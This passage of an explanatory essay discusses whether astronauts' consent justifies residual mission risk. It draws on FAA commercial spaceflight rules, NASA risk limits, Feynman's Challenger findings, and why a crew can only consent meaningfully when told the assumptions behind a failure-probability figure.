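Even a good programme leaves some risk, and people disagree about whether a crew's consent is enough to justify that risk. American law relies heavily on consent for private spaceflight. Under the FAA's *14 CFR Part 460*, a company must tell its crew in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. It must also test the vehicle's hardware and software in flight before carrying passengers. Congress has barred the FAA until 2028 from making most rules whose only purpose is to protect the people on board.

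NASA, rather than the astronauts, sets a maximum tolerable risk for each type of mission, and it expects designers to produce the safest practical system within limits of weight, money and time. When no backup can protect against a hazard, the director of the Johnson Space Center must agree to the risk on the crew's behalf. For commercial flights to the space station, NASA asked for no more than a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew. The 1 percent used for the base is nearly three times as high, and it covers only one system.

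The argument for consent is that adults may take risks for things they value. Mountaineers and test pilots do so, and the first people on Mars might willingly accept a 5 percent chance of dying there. A rule that demanded near certainty of survival could prevent anyone from ever going. Astronauts also know far more about the dangers than most people who agree to something risky.

The main objection is that the value of consent depends on the information behind it. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttles eventually made 135 flights, and two ended in disaster. An astronaut who agreed to fly based on the managers' figure had agreed to a much smaller risk than the one she was taking.

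A crew on a base also cannot withdraw their consent once they have left Earth. Six people share the same air, so one who is willing to give the agent more authority is accepting a risk on behalf of the other five. Career pressure affects consent too, because an astronaut who refuses a mission may never get another.

The crew's consent best justifies accepting the risk that remains after engineers have done the practical tests, and it is a poor reason to skip 60 trials of a backup. The crew should also be told the assumptions behind any risk figure they receive. For the programme described here, the chance of disaster could be as high as 0.2, 2 or 19 percent, depending on how often the controller and its backup fail together, so a crew told only the 0.2 percent figure would not have given informed consent.
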